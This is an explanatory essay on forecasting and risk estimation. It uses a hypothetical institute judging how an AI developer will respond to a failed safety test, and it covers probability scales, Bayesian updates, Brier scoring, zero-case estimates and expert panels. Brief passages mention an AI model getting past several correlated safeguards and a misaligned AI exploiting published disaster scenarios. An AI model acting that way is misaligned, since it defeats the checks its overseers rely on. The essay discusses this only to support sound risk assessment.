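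Official scales now do roughly what he wanted. The American scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The British scale is the "probability yardstick" in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US term | Range | UK term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
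| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

These scales work poorly for a list of competing courses. In American terms A and B are both "unlikely", D is "very unlikely", and C is on the line between the two. A minister would learn that every course is unlikely but couldn't tell which was most likely. In British terms B is a "realistic possibility", which is better, but C and D are both "highly unlikely" although C is twice as probable.

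Probability scales also change. A slide by Omand (2010), in *Science advice and the management of risk in government and business*, shows the yardstick of the time, on which "realistic possibility" covered 25% to 50%. Course A would have been called a "realistic possibility" then but is called "unlikely" now. A reader comparing an old assessment with a new one could wrongly conclude that the developer had become less inclined to delay.

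Readers don't reliably follow the scales. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 members of the public sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant by words such as "unlikely". When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. A link to the official table raised the overlap to only 39%, and fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it. Printing the range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%.

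That measure was rather harsh, because people lost marks for giving a narrower range inside the official one. Someone who took "likely" to mean 60–75% scored 60%, although every figure in that range counts as likely on the American scale. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reanalysed the data without this penalty and found 51% agreement for words alone and 82% with brackets. The brackets still helped most, and people still had the most trouble understanding "unlikely", which is the American term for the institute's two leading courses.

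Professionals also disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey that found general agreement about "probable" but much disagreement about other terms. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one took it to mean 8%. Some may have thought that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche was high. This is a particular problem for threat assessment, because an analyst who calls D "likely" when she means "alarmingly likely for something so bad" has mixed danger into the ranking by likelihood.

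The British guidance favours words over figures because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This is a fair worry, but the guidance already has a better remedy, which is to report separately how confident the analyst is in the basis for the judgement. The American directive also separates confidence from likelihood, and forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence. The institute could write that D has a probability of 0.10. It could then add that its confidence is low, because it has no information from inside the company and one good source could change the figure a lot.

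Kent wanted to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. But an analyst can't call one course of action on a list "possible" and leave it without an estimate. If she gives A, B and C a total probability of 0.90, she has implicitly given everything else 0.10.

### Making the list add up

The probabilities assigned to a list of courses make sense only if the courses are *exclusive*, meaning that no two can both happen, and *exhaustive*, meaning that one of them must. The probabilities must then add up to one.

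Courses of action are usually mutually exclusive only if their definitions include a date. The developer could release its model to vetted customers in June and to everyone in August, so B and C can both happen eventually. The institute could define each course by what the developer has done one month after the planned launch. It also has to decide in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as a developer that calls its customers "vetted" but accepts everyone who applies. Otherwise people who made different forecasts may all claim to have been right.

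The invented figures fail the other test because those for A to D add up to one, leaving no probability for E, the release of a weakened public version, or for courses nobody has thought of. A sound list needs an entry for "something else". If the institute gave that entry 0.15, it would have to multiply the other figures by 0.85, making A about 0.26, B 0.34, C 0.17 and D 0.09.

The probability of "something else" is hard to judge, because people give a possibility more weight once somebody has named it. If the analyst splits "something else" into "scraps the model", "sells it to a rival", "releases a weakened version" and "splits the company in two", she will think of reasons for each. The four probabilities may well add up to 0.30 instead of 0.15. Tetlock's specialists made this kind of mistake when the probabilities of their branching scenarios added up to more than 100%.

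The effect can distort a comparison even when the total is right. An analyst who is worried about misuse might list five ways for the developer to release its model recklessly and only one way for it to delay. After she rescales the probabilities to add up to one, the reckless courses may still have too large a share. She can check this by asking a second analyst for the probability of reckless release as a whole before he sees her five versions. If he says 0.20 and her five versions total 0.45, they should find out why before averaging their estimates.

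### Signs chosen in advance

Army staffs choose indicators, the signs that would distinguish one course of action from another, by comparing the opponent's possible courses. They mark the places where events would differ as *named areas of interest*, estimate when each event should occur, and enter the signs, places and times in an *event matrix*. Inactivity also counts as an indicator, for example when a road is empty at the hour tanks should be on it.

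The "places" to watch at a company are mostly offices, documents and websites. A small event matrix for the developer might look like this:

| Where to look | When | Sign | Course it would favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's customer website | By two weeks before launch | A vetted-access programme opens for applications | B |
| Launch customers' own announcements | The month before launch | Several customers postpone products that depend on the model | A or D |
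| The company's published safety policy | Any time before launch | The pass mark for the failed test changes | C |
| Internal access records | From now on | Employees outside the testing team start using the model | D |

The institute could check the first three from its own offices, but it could check the last only if its agreement with the company allowed this. The most dangerous course on the original list is therefore also the hardest to monitor.

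A sign's usefulness depends on how early it appears as well as how clear it is. The Army notes that an enemy clearing lanes through its own obstacles usually does so immediately before an attack. This is strong evidence, but it leaves the defender little time. A weaker sign that appears a month earlier may be more useful to an institute that needs three weeks to prepare a test.

A list of signs can also be too broad. The Army's list of signs that an enemy may be about to attack includes both extensive drills and the end of drills, and both heavy radio traffic and radio silence. Each can make sense, since units rehearse and then stop when they are ready, but a staff that expects an attack could treat almost anything it observes as confirmation. To prevent this, the analyst should write down how probable each sign is by a given date under *every* course of action before she checks for any of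 them.

### Working through one update

Suppose the developer opens a vetted-access programme two weeks before the planned launch. The institute had judged in advance that the chance of this was 0.1 if the developer was going to delay, 0.8 if it was planning a vetted release, 0.2 if it was planning a full release, and 0.1 if it was going to keep the model internal. The table applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each course of action by the matching figure, then dividing each product by their total so that the results add up to one.

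| Course | Before | Probability of the news | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Delay | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| B. Vetted customers only | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| C. Release to all, threshold revised | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| D. Internal use only | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.40 | 1.00 |

B's probability has doubled, and the chance of something else has fallen from 0.60 to 0.20, but B is still ranked first. A reader given only the rank order would see A and C change places and might think little had happened.

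Suppose the date passes and no programme appears. The probabilities of this under A to D are 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the same arithmetic gives revised probabilities of 0.45, 0.13, 0.27 and 0.15. B drops from first place to last, but an institute that revised its ranking only when something happened would still be preparing for B.

The result depends on judgements that are open to reasonable dispute. A company planning a delay might open the programme anyway, to be ready for the later launch. If the chance of that is 0.3 instead of 0.1, B ends up at about 0.70 and A at 0.20. B is still well ahead, so the institute doesn't need to settle which figure is right before moving its testers. If the choice of figure had changed what the testers should do, it would be worth asking people who have run such programmes.

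The list needs a "something else" entry because Bayes' rule multiplies starting probabilities, so a course that starts at zero stays at zero. If the institute starts that entry at 0.15 and gives the news a probability of 0.3 under it, B rises to about 0.71 instead of 0.80, and "something else" falls to about 0.12. The 0.3 is little better than a guess, since it covers courses that nobody has described. But leaving the entry out is a more extreme guess, because it gives all those courses a probability of zero.

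### Scoring the forecast

When the outcome is known, the institute can measure how good its probabilities were. The *Brier score* takes each course on the list, subtracts 1 from its probability if it happened and 0 if it didn't, squares the results and adds them up. Zero is perfect, and 2 is the worst possible score. If B happens, the score for the original figures is

(0.30 − 0)² + (0.40 − 1)² + (0.20 − 0)² + (0.10 − 0)² = 0.50.

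The revised figures score about 0.056, so the update helped a great deal. But if the developer delays, the original figures score 0.70 and the revised ones about 1.51. The rule penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. An analyst who thinks B has a 0.40 chance but reports it as certain will score 0 if B happens and 2 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 1.2. If she reports her honest figures, her expected score is 0.70.

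The same arithmetic can help the institute choose what to watch. If its judgements about the access programme are right, checking for the programme will reduce the expected score from 0.70 to about 0.55, averaged over whether or not it finds one. An indicator that barely lowers the expected score is probably not worth a week of an analyst's time, even if it sounds interesting.

The institute would need dozens of scored forecasts to judge a forecaster, so it should also forecast smaller things that resolve often, such as whether a model will launch on its announced date.

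### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Few intelligence agencies score their forecasts, but one Canadian unit gave numerical probabilities for years. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, assessed 1,514 of its forecasts from reports written between March 2005 and December 2011. Of these, 94% were on the right side of 50%. The average Brier score was 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always forecasting the overall frequency of events would have scored 0.240. Both figures would double on the scale used above.

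The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called probable happened more often than they said, and events they called improbable happened less often. Their underconfidence was worse on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers, perhaps because analysts become more cautious when a mistake would be embarrassing. A follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 could be coded, and again found good accuracy and underconfidence.

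These results are impressive, but the analysts largely chose what to forecast, and a forecast that two countries won't go to war in the next six months will usually be right. About 20% of the numerical forecasts in the first study had outcomes too ambiguous to score. Counting them with partial marks raised the average score only to 0.090, so leaving them out doesn't explain the good results. Barnes had promoted the use of numbers in what appears to be the same unit, so he had an interest in its results.

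Mandel and Barnes also showed that a simple correction made the forecasts fit the outcomes better on average. It pushed every forecast away from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 10% became zero. Applied to the developer, it would delete D, the course the institute most needs to remember. A correction that improves average accuracy can therefore make a threat list worse. Analysts could correct the middle of the scale and leave the small probabilities alone until they have enough scored cases to judge those separately.

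A forecasting tournament offers a fairer comparison because everyone answers questions set by someone else. From 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an American agency that funds intelligence research, paid five university groups to compete. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on one group's first two years. The group started with 2,246 participants in the first year and 1,648 in the second, and scored them on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

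The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and to receive either no training or a module of about 45 minutes. The more effective module, on probability, taught people to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers also grouped the top 2% of forecasters from the first year, whom they called *superforecasters*, into elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores for the second year on the 0-to-2 scale, grouped by when people made their forecasts. Someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.50.

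| Group, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Teams, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Teams, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Untrained people working alone did little better than chance in the first week. Teams did better than individuals, and training usually helped a little. The superforecasters did best by far, and didn't fall back towards the average in their second year, as they would have if they had only been lucky. Their scores reflect both individual skill and the benefit of working with other good forecasters, because the researchers grouped them together.

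Everyone's forecasts improved as a question's closing date approached, which suggests that an institute should revise its ranking often instead of publishing it once. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the tournament's participants and found that participants who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. Frequent updating could partly reflect interest in the question, so requiring daily updates from an analyst who lacks that interest might achieve less.

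Forecasting methods are much harder to compare when reports contain no numbers. To test whether an internal prediction market was more accurate than ordinary American intelligence reports, which did not state probabilities, researchers had people read the reports and guess the probabilities that the authors had in mind. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, a commentary on that work, objects that the guesses closely followed the readers' own opinions. The readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market.

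A language model can give a probability for every course of action in seconds, and the institute can score these forecasts the same way it scores people's. Models' trouble with expressing uncertainty and their tendency to shift toward the user's view are reasons for caution. But the evaluations that found these weaknesses didn't score forecasts against later events, so a model could still forecast well. To test this, the institute would need questions whose answers appeared after the model's training ended, because otherwise it might be measuring what the model remembers. It should also avoid treating ten answers from one model as ten independent opinions, since they will probably share the same errors.

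### When the actor reads the ranking

When the institute publishes a forecast, the developer can read it and change its plans. Suppose the institute announces that the developer has a 0.20 chance of revising its threshold and releasing to everyone. Journalists ask the company about it, a regulator calls, and the managers drop the idea. Publishing a forecast can also make the predicted action more likely. If the institute announces that a rival will probably launch early, the developer may hurry to launch first, and the rival may then hurry too.

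Publishing the ranking can also lead an actor who wants to avoid attention to change course. A developer that learns the institute has booked its testers for B and made little provision for D knows that D will get little scrutiny. Military staffs rarely face this problem because they keep their rankings secret, which an institute that advises the public can't always do.

In principle, a published forecast can allow for its own effect. Let f(p) be the true probability of C after the institute publishes the figure p. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p. Suppose the developer responds gradually, so that f(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p. Then publishing 0.20 is accurate, because it brings the true probability to 0.20. But suppose instead that a regulator steps in whenever the published figure is 0.25 or more, which reduces the true probability from 0.30 to 0.10. Then no figure is accurate, because the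 true probability is 0.30 if the institute publishes anything below 0.25 and 0.10 otherwise.

The institute can avoid this problem by forecasting under stated conditions, such as a 0.30 chance of C if the regulator does nothing and a 0.10 chance if it steps in. These figures are also more useful to the regulator because they show how much stepping in would be expected to help. The institute could then score the forecast whose condition was met. It could not score the other, so it would be hard to prove that the warning had prevented anything.

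A successful warning may look like a bad forecast. If an institute assigns C a probability of 0.70 and persuades the regulator to act, and this prevents the release, the forecast will get a poor Brier score. If the institute's director judges analysts by their scores alone, they will learn to warn less, or too late to matter. The institute should therefore record its probabilities privately before it warns anyone, then record who acted on the warning. Reviewers can then at least separate the forecasts that nobody acted on, which they can score as usual, from those that may have changed the outcome.

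## Estimating likelihood when few cases have been observed

The probabilities in the testing institute's tables so far are invented. A real institute would want to start from past cases, but it would find very few, because advanced AI models are new and only a handful of companies train them. The models also change between cases, so what a developer did about a failed test three years ago may be a poor guide to what it will do with a far more capable model now. Many cases also never become public, because nobody notices them or whoever notices keeps quiet.

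To measure how much AI adds to cyberattacks, analysts need to know what attacks look like without it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their report on a workshop of 22 experts, that this baseline will become harder to find as attackers use AI routinely. Researchers may then have to recreate it in experiments with recruited participants.

### No cases in four years

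Suppose the institute has kept records for four years and found no cases of course D, in which a developer withholds a model that failed a safety test but uses it widely inside the company. An observed frequency of zero doesn't show that D is impossible.

One approach is to find the highest rate that is still plausible after four years without a case. If cases arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year (a Poisson process), the probability of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.75. The general form is the *rule of three*, which says that after n years without a case, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. To work with a yearly probability p instead, an analyst can solve (1 − p)⁴ = 0.05, which gives about 0.53. The two results agree because an average of 0.75 cases a year means a 53% chance of at least one case in a given year.

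To get a best guess rather than an upper bound, the analyst needs a *prior*, a distribution that describes what she believed before she saw the record. Laplace's rule of succession uses a prior in which every yearly probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After s cases in n years, it gives a yearly probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 1/6.

Another common choice is a gamma distribution over the yearly rate of cases. If it has shape a and rate parameter b, its mean after s cases in n years is (a + s)/(b + n). Statisticians who want to assume as little as possible use a = 0.5 and b close to zero. With no cases in four years, the estimate is then about 0.5/4, or 0.125 cases a year.

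| Method | Estimate after four years without a case |
|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 |
| Rule of three (95% upper bound on the rate) | 0.75 cases a year |
| Exact 95% upper bound on the yearly probability | 0.53 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.17 |
| Gamma prior, shape 0.5, negligible rate | 0.125 cases a year |
| Gamma prior, shape 1, rate 2 | 0.17 cases a year |
| Gamma prior, shape 1, rate 50 | 0.019 cases a year |

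The last two rows show estimates from analysts who had opinions beforehand. One expected a case every two years, and the other expected one every fifty. Because no cases were observed, the first analyst's estimate fell by two-thirds while the second's barely changed, so they still differ by a factor of nine. With so little data, the estimate depends mainly on the prior, so an analyst who doesn't state her prior leaves out the most important part of her estimate.

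Claiming to have no opinion doesn't solve this. Laplace's rule and the gamma prior with shape 0.5 are both meant to express ignorance, but they give different estimates. The estimate from Laplace's rule also depends on the unit of time. If the analyst counts 48 months without a case instead of four years without one, the estimated probability for the coming year is about 0.20 instead of 0.17.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire when the figure goes into later calculations, and says it is better to be "candid than conservative". If an institute had tracked ten unrelated courses of action for four years, none of which had ever happened, and gave each the upper bound of 0.53 as its yearly probability, it would expect about five of them next year. If those figures were right, the chance of none occurring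 in those four years would have been about one in ten trillion. The institute also couldn't rank the ten by likelihood, since they would all have the same probability.

The calculations treat the four years as alike, which is doubtful when models improve so fast. The analyst could count the latest year in full and give each earlier year half the weight of the year after it. Her four years would then count as 1.875, and the gamma estimate would rise from 0.125 to about 0.27. I know of no standard rate for this discount, so she would have to defend her choice of rate as well.

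### Comparable cases

A prior can come from a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting frequency. Reliability engineers do this for equipment that has never failed. In *Zero failure data*, Atwood and Vaurio (2014) find that borrowing data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results than a prior that assumes ignorance.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as similar. Suppose the institute wants a starting probability for A, the course in which the developer delays its release. It could use any of these invented records:

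| Reference class | Cases | Delays | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This developer's own failed tests | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Failed tests disclosed by any AI developer | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Software launches with a serious known fault | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The developer's own record is the most relevant, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. There are many software launches, but most of their faults couldn't have hurt anyone. The share of AI developers that delayed is probably too high, because companies have a reason to announce a delay but not to mention the test if they launch anyway.

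The analyst can combine classes instead of picking one. If she treats the software record as worth ten AI cases, it contributes 1.5 delays in ten, and adding the six delays in eight gives 7.5 out of 18, or 42%. If she gives all hundred launches full weight, she gets 19%, and if she treats them as worth only two cases, she gets 63%. Engineers with data on many types of pump can measure how much failure rates vary between types and set the weight from that. The institute has too few classes to do the same, so she has to set the weight by judging how closely an AI company resembles a software company.

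The analyst should at least choose the reference classes before looking at the shares. Otherwise, if she already expects a delay, she will find good reasons to prefer the class with the 75% share. If the estimates from several reasonable classes would lead to different plans, the decision-maker needs to see all of those estimates.

### Near misses

A near miss is a sequence of events that came close to causing harm before something stopped it. Near misses are more common than disasters, so an analyst can count them even when few disasters have been observed.

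For course D, the institute might count the times managers cut off access for employees outside the testing team who had started using a model that failed a test. Suppose this happened six times in four years, or 1.5 times a year. The rate of full-blown cases is 1.5 times the probability that managers fail to act. They acted all six times, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/8 chance that they fail to act next time and a rate of about 0.19 a year.

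This is no improvement on the estimates without near misses, because the last step still has no recorded failures. But the institute can now study that step separately, for example by asking the company to run 50 unannounced drills. If managers missed two of them, the failure rate would be about 4% and the rate of D about 0.06 a year. Drills may underestimate both rates, because managers may be quicker to shut off access when nobody important wants to keep it.

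Nuclear engineers use the same idea on a much larger scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 broke catastrophic reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues take inspiration from the study, but point out that its method only works if engineers can list most of the ways a system can fail. Making such a list is much harder for a general-purpose AI model.

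The smaller events may also be linked. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all three fail once in a thousand tries. But an AI model that can get past one safeguard is probably good at getting past others. If the other two each fail half the time once the first has failed, all three fail once in forty tries. Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models assume independence. The assumption is understandable, since a risk model with ten quantities has 45 pairs that could be linked, but it can cause a much larger error than any of the disagreements over priors.

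### Cases nobody reports

Even a count of observed cases needs correcting for the ones that stay hidden. Suppose the institute finds ten published cases of some kind of misuse, and estimates that 20% of cases are detected and that victims or companies disclose half of those. The chance that a case becomes public is then 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, so ten published cases imply about 10/0.10 = 100 cases in total.

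The 20% is hard to know because nobody can count undetected cases directly. If the true figure is 10%, there were about 200 cases, and if it's 40%, there were about 50. Even if both percentages are right, the estimate could be off by chance, since 70 or 140 real cases could easily have produced ten published ones.

The hidden cases are probably also less severe on average than the published ones, because people notice a shut hospital more readily than a stolen password. Suppose four of the ten published cases were severe, and that every severe case becomes public but only one in ten minor cases does. Then there were four severe cases and about 60 minor ones, but an analyst who multiplied both published counts by ten would report 40 severe cases.

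For the same reason, a rising count may only reflect better reporting. If a new law forced companies to disclose everything they detected, ten published cases could become twenty even if the amount of misuse stayed the same.

Reports can mislead in other ways. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record AI's part in finding or using them, even when other sources confirm it. Estimates of damage vary widely between sources. It is also hard to decide how much of an incident to attribute to the AI and how much to the person using it, and attributing more to the AI would raise the count.

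Hidden cases matter most when the count is zero. Course D takes place inside a company that would prefer not to disclose it. If only one case in ten became known, four years without a known case would put the upper bound at about 7.5 real cases a year, not 0.75. The absence of known cases is decent evidence against a course of action that people would notice. For one they would probably miss, such as Course D, it is almost worthless unless the institute improves its chances of finding out.

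### Pricing imagined events

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate losses from AI disasters that have never happened. It follows the model of an exercise in a US terrorism insurance programme. The exercise specifies a car bomb on a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with a given quantity of radioactive caesium and a given wind direction. Insurers have had to estimate their losses from this attack even though nobody has ever set off such a bomb there.

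Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not observed, and those that, in their phrase, God alone knows. Writing a scenario moves an event from unknown to imagined, and a disaster moves it to observed. Events never move back. An analyst who relies on history considers only observed events and any others she happens to think of. She is likely to believe that the worst past event is the worst possible one, which Nassim Taleb has called the Lucretius problem.

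They describe losses with a *compound Poisson process*, a standard insurance model. Catastrophes arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss Z, drawn from a distribution with mean ξ. If N(t) catastrophes have happened by time t, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t),

and the expected loss per year is λξ. (The full model also has a slow-moving component, which they set aside.)

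Suppose a familiar kind of AI fraud causes two incidents a year at $50 million each, for an expected annual loss of $100 million. Someone then imagines a power grid failure that would cost $20 billion, and underwriters estimate its rate at 0.01 a year. This adds $200 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $300 million. An analyst who doesn't write scenarios might have a 25% chance of thinking of the grid failure, so on average she would include only $50 million of that $200 million. In general, she underestimates the expected annual loss by an average of (1 − π)λξ for each imagined event, where π is her chance of thinking of it, λ is its annual rate and ξ is its cost. She would also underestimate how much losses vary from year to year. The standard deviation of annual losses is about $70 million with the fraud alone and about $2 billion with the grid failure included.

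In this procedure, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who acts, what they do, and at which points a different action would have prevented it. A community of underwriters then estimates how often such an event would occur and what it would cost, and updates its estimates from any real events. The agency combines the figures, publishes them with the story, and writes the next story. The process continues as long as another round seems worth the effort. The gains are probably largest in the early rounds, before everyone else has thought of the same events.

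The separation between writers and underwriters is the most important part of the design. Writers have a strong incentive to make a story gripping, and Carroll's experiment on the 1976 election suggests that merely imagining an outcome makes it seem more likely. Independent underwriters can read the story sceptically and give it a rate close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues worry especially about a "red line" event, whose expected loss would lead a regulator to delay or prohibit AI. A single inflated estimate can push the total over that line, and this is more likely early on, when there are few other rounds to average it with.

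However, the separation protects only against the writers' attachment to their stories. The underwriters still read the story, and vivid detail raised professional forecasters' estimates in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. The underwriters also have to decide how wide a class of similar events they are pricing, because the probability of that exact bomb on that exact corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero. The insurance exercise avoids this problem because insurers estimate what the bomb would cost them, not how likely it is. The exercise is therefore a precedent for estimating losses but not for estimating probabilities, which is harder.

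Their mathematical results are also weaker than they first appear. The unspeculative analyst is "biased" relative to the speculative estimate, not relative to the true loss. Adding events with positive expected losses always raises the total, so an analyst who leaves them out must get a lower figure. Whether the higher figure is closer to the truth depends on the underwriters' errors in estimating the size of losses, which the model assumes average out to zero. In the hopeful case about anxious stories, it also assumes that these errors shrink as the imagined calamity grows. I'd have guessed the reverse, since underwriters have less experience of larger calamities.

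Some of the other assumptions are easier to fix. The basic model treats arrivals as memoryless, but one successful attack may inspire several more, and a power failure can cause losses in finance and transport. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this and think the model could accommodate it. The model also requires events that don't overlap. If the agency writes five versions of the grid failure and the underwriters set a high price on each, the total will be too high, just as splitting "something else" into parts inflates its estimated probability. Publishing the scenarios could teach attackers or help a misaligned AI system choose something people hadn't prepared for, so Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some private.

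Nobody has yet run the whole procedure on AI, and Carpenter and colleagues say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it's useful. The institute could adopt the separation of roles now. If its writers produce a story about course E, someone else should estimate the probability.

### Asking experts in a structured way

When underwriters price an event that has never happened, they are giving expert judgement. Established methods exist for collecting such judgements, and the simplest improvement is to find out which experts are good at making them.

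Roger Cooke's Classical Model weights experts by their performance on *calibration questions*, whose answers the researchers know or will learn during the study. For each question, experts give several percentiles of their probability distribution, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. Researchers then score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness, as *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains for a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease. Statistical accuracy measures how well the true answers fit the expert's stated probabilities. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving ranges wide enough to cover every possibility.

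Researchers multiply each expert's accuracy and informativeness scores to get a weight. An expert whose accuracy falls below a cutoff gets no weight, according to *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, which defends a study of sea-level rise. Suppose one expert on course D scores 0.40 for accuracy and 1.2 for informativeness, and another scores 0.10 and 2.0. The products are 0.48 and 0.20, or about 71% and 29% of the total weight. If the experts put the chance of D at 0.02 and 0.10 respectively, the weighted average is about 0.04. A third expert whose narrow ranges nearly always missed the true value would get no weight, however confident or eminent.

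The calibration questions have to resemble the questions the panel is asked to answer. *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* describes them as "closely related to the variables of interest". A panel on AI cyberattacks can draw such questions from decades of breach reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that a panel on biological attacks has no comparable database and must reason about attacks that haven't occurred.

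Delphi studies collect experts' estimates over repeated rounds instead of weighting them. Experts anonymously give their estimates and reasons, read one another's answers, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons lets experts see when they disagree only about definitions.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of 24 types of risk, the panel gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage) within five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. The panel put this chance at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities.

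These numbers are hard to use as probabilities. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85%. But the risks aren't independent, and some overlap, since an AI system that helps to make a weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Saeri and colleagues say the figures summarise what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies. The scale may also have raised the estimates, because people who have to spread their probability over five levels of harm will probably put some in each level, including the top.

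Experts can also have trouble with the format. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to prevent this with practice questions, advice on forecasting, and superforecasters who question the experts' reasons. Yet in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one expert asked to estimate the effect of AI help gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without it, apparently by overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same estimate whether the AI could solve easy tasks or hard ones. A facilitator could catch both mistakes in a few minutes, but averaging the estimates would have hidden them.

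Using language models as panellists is cheaper than using human experts, and several groups have tried it. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's and were biased upwards.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the same group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. According to an early description, the panel included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The published summary gives medians but not the number of respondents.

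The panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031 and an even chance of coming by 2035.

Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough probability of 16% by 2031 for an event from any AI-related cause. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a higher figure, 21.5%, although it was estimating a single type of risk over a slightly shorter period, with the same financial threshold and a far higher threshold for deaths. Part of the gap may arise because the Delphi study used means, which a few very high answers can pull up, and counted intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. Even so, the two large expert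 panels were surveyed within a year of each other, and an institute that used only one would miss the difference between their estimates.

The panel also considered a global catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The experts gave separate figures for a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

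| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A median can hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from differences between experts. Disagreement can be far greater on the worst outcomes. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, so an average of about 10% would describe neither group.

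One forecast directly concerns a course of action, whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. People who expected a restriction early pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to new European powers due in August 2026. Those who expected it late thought that voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology after its release.

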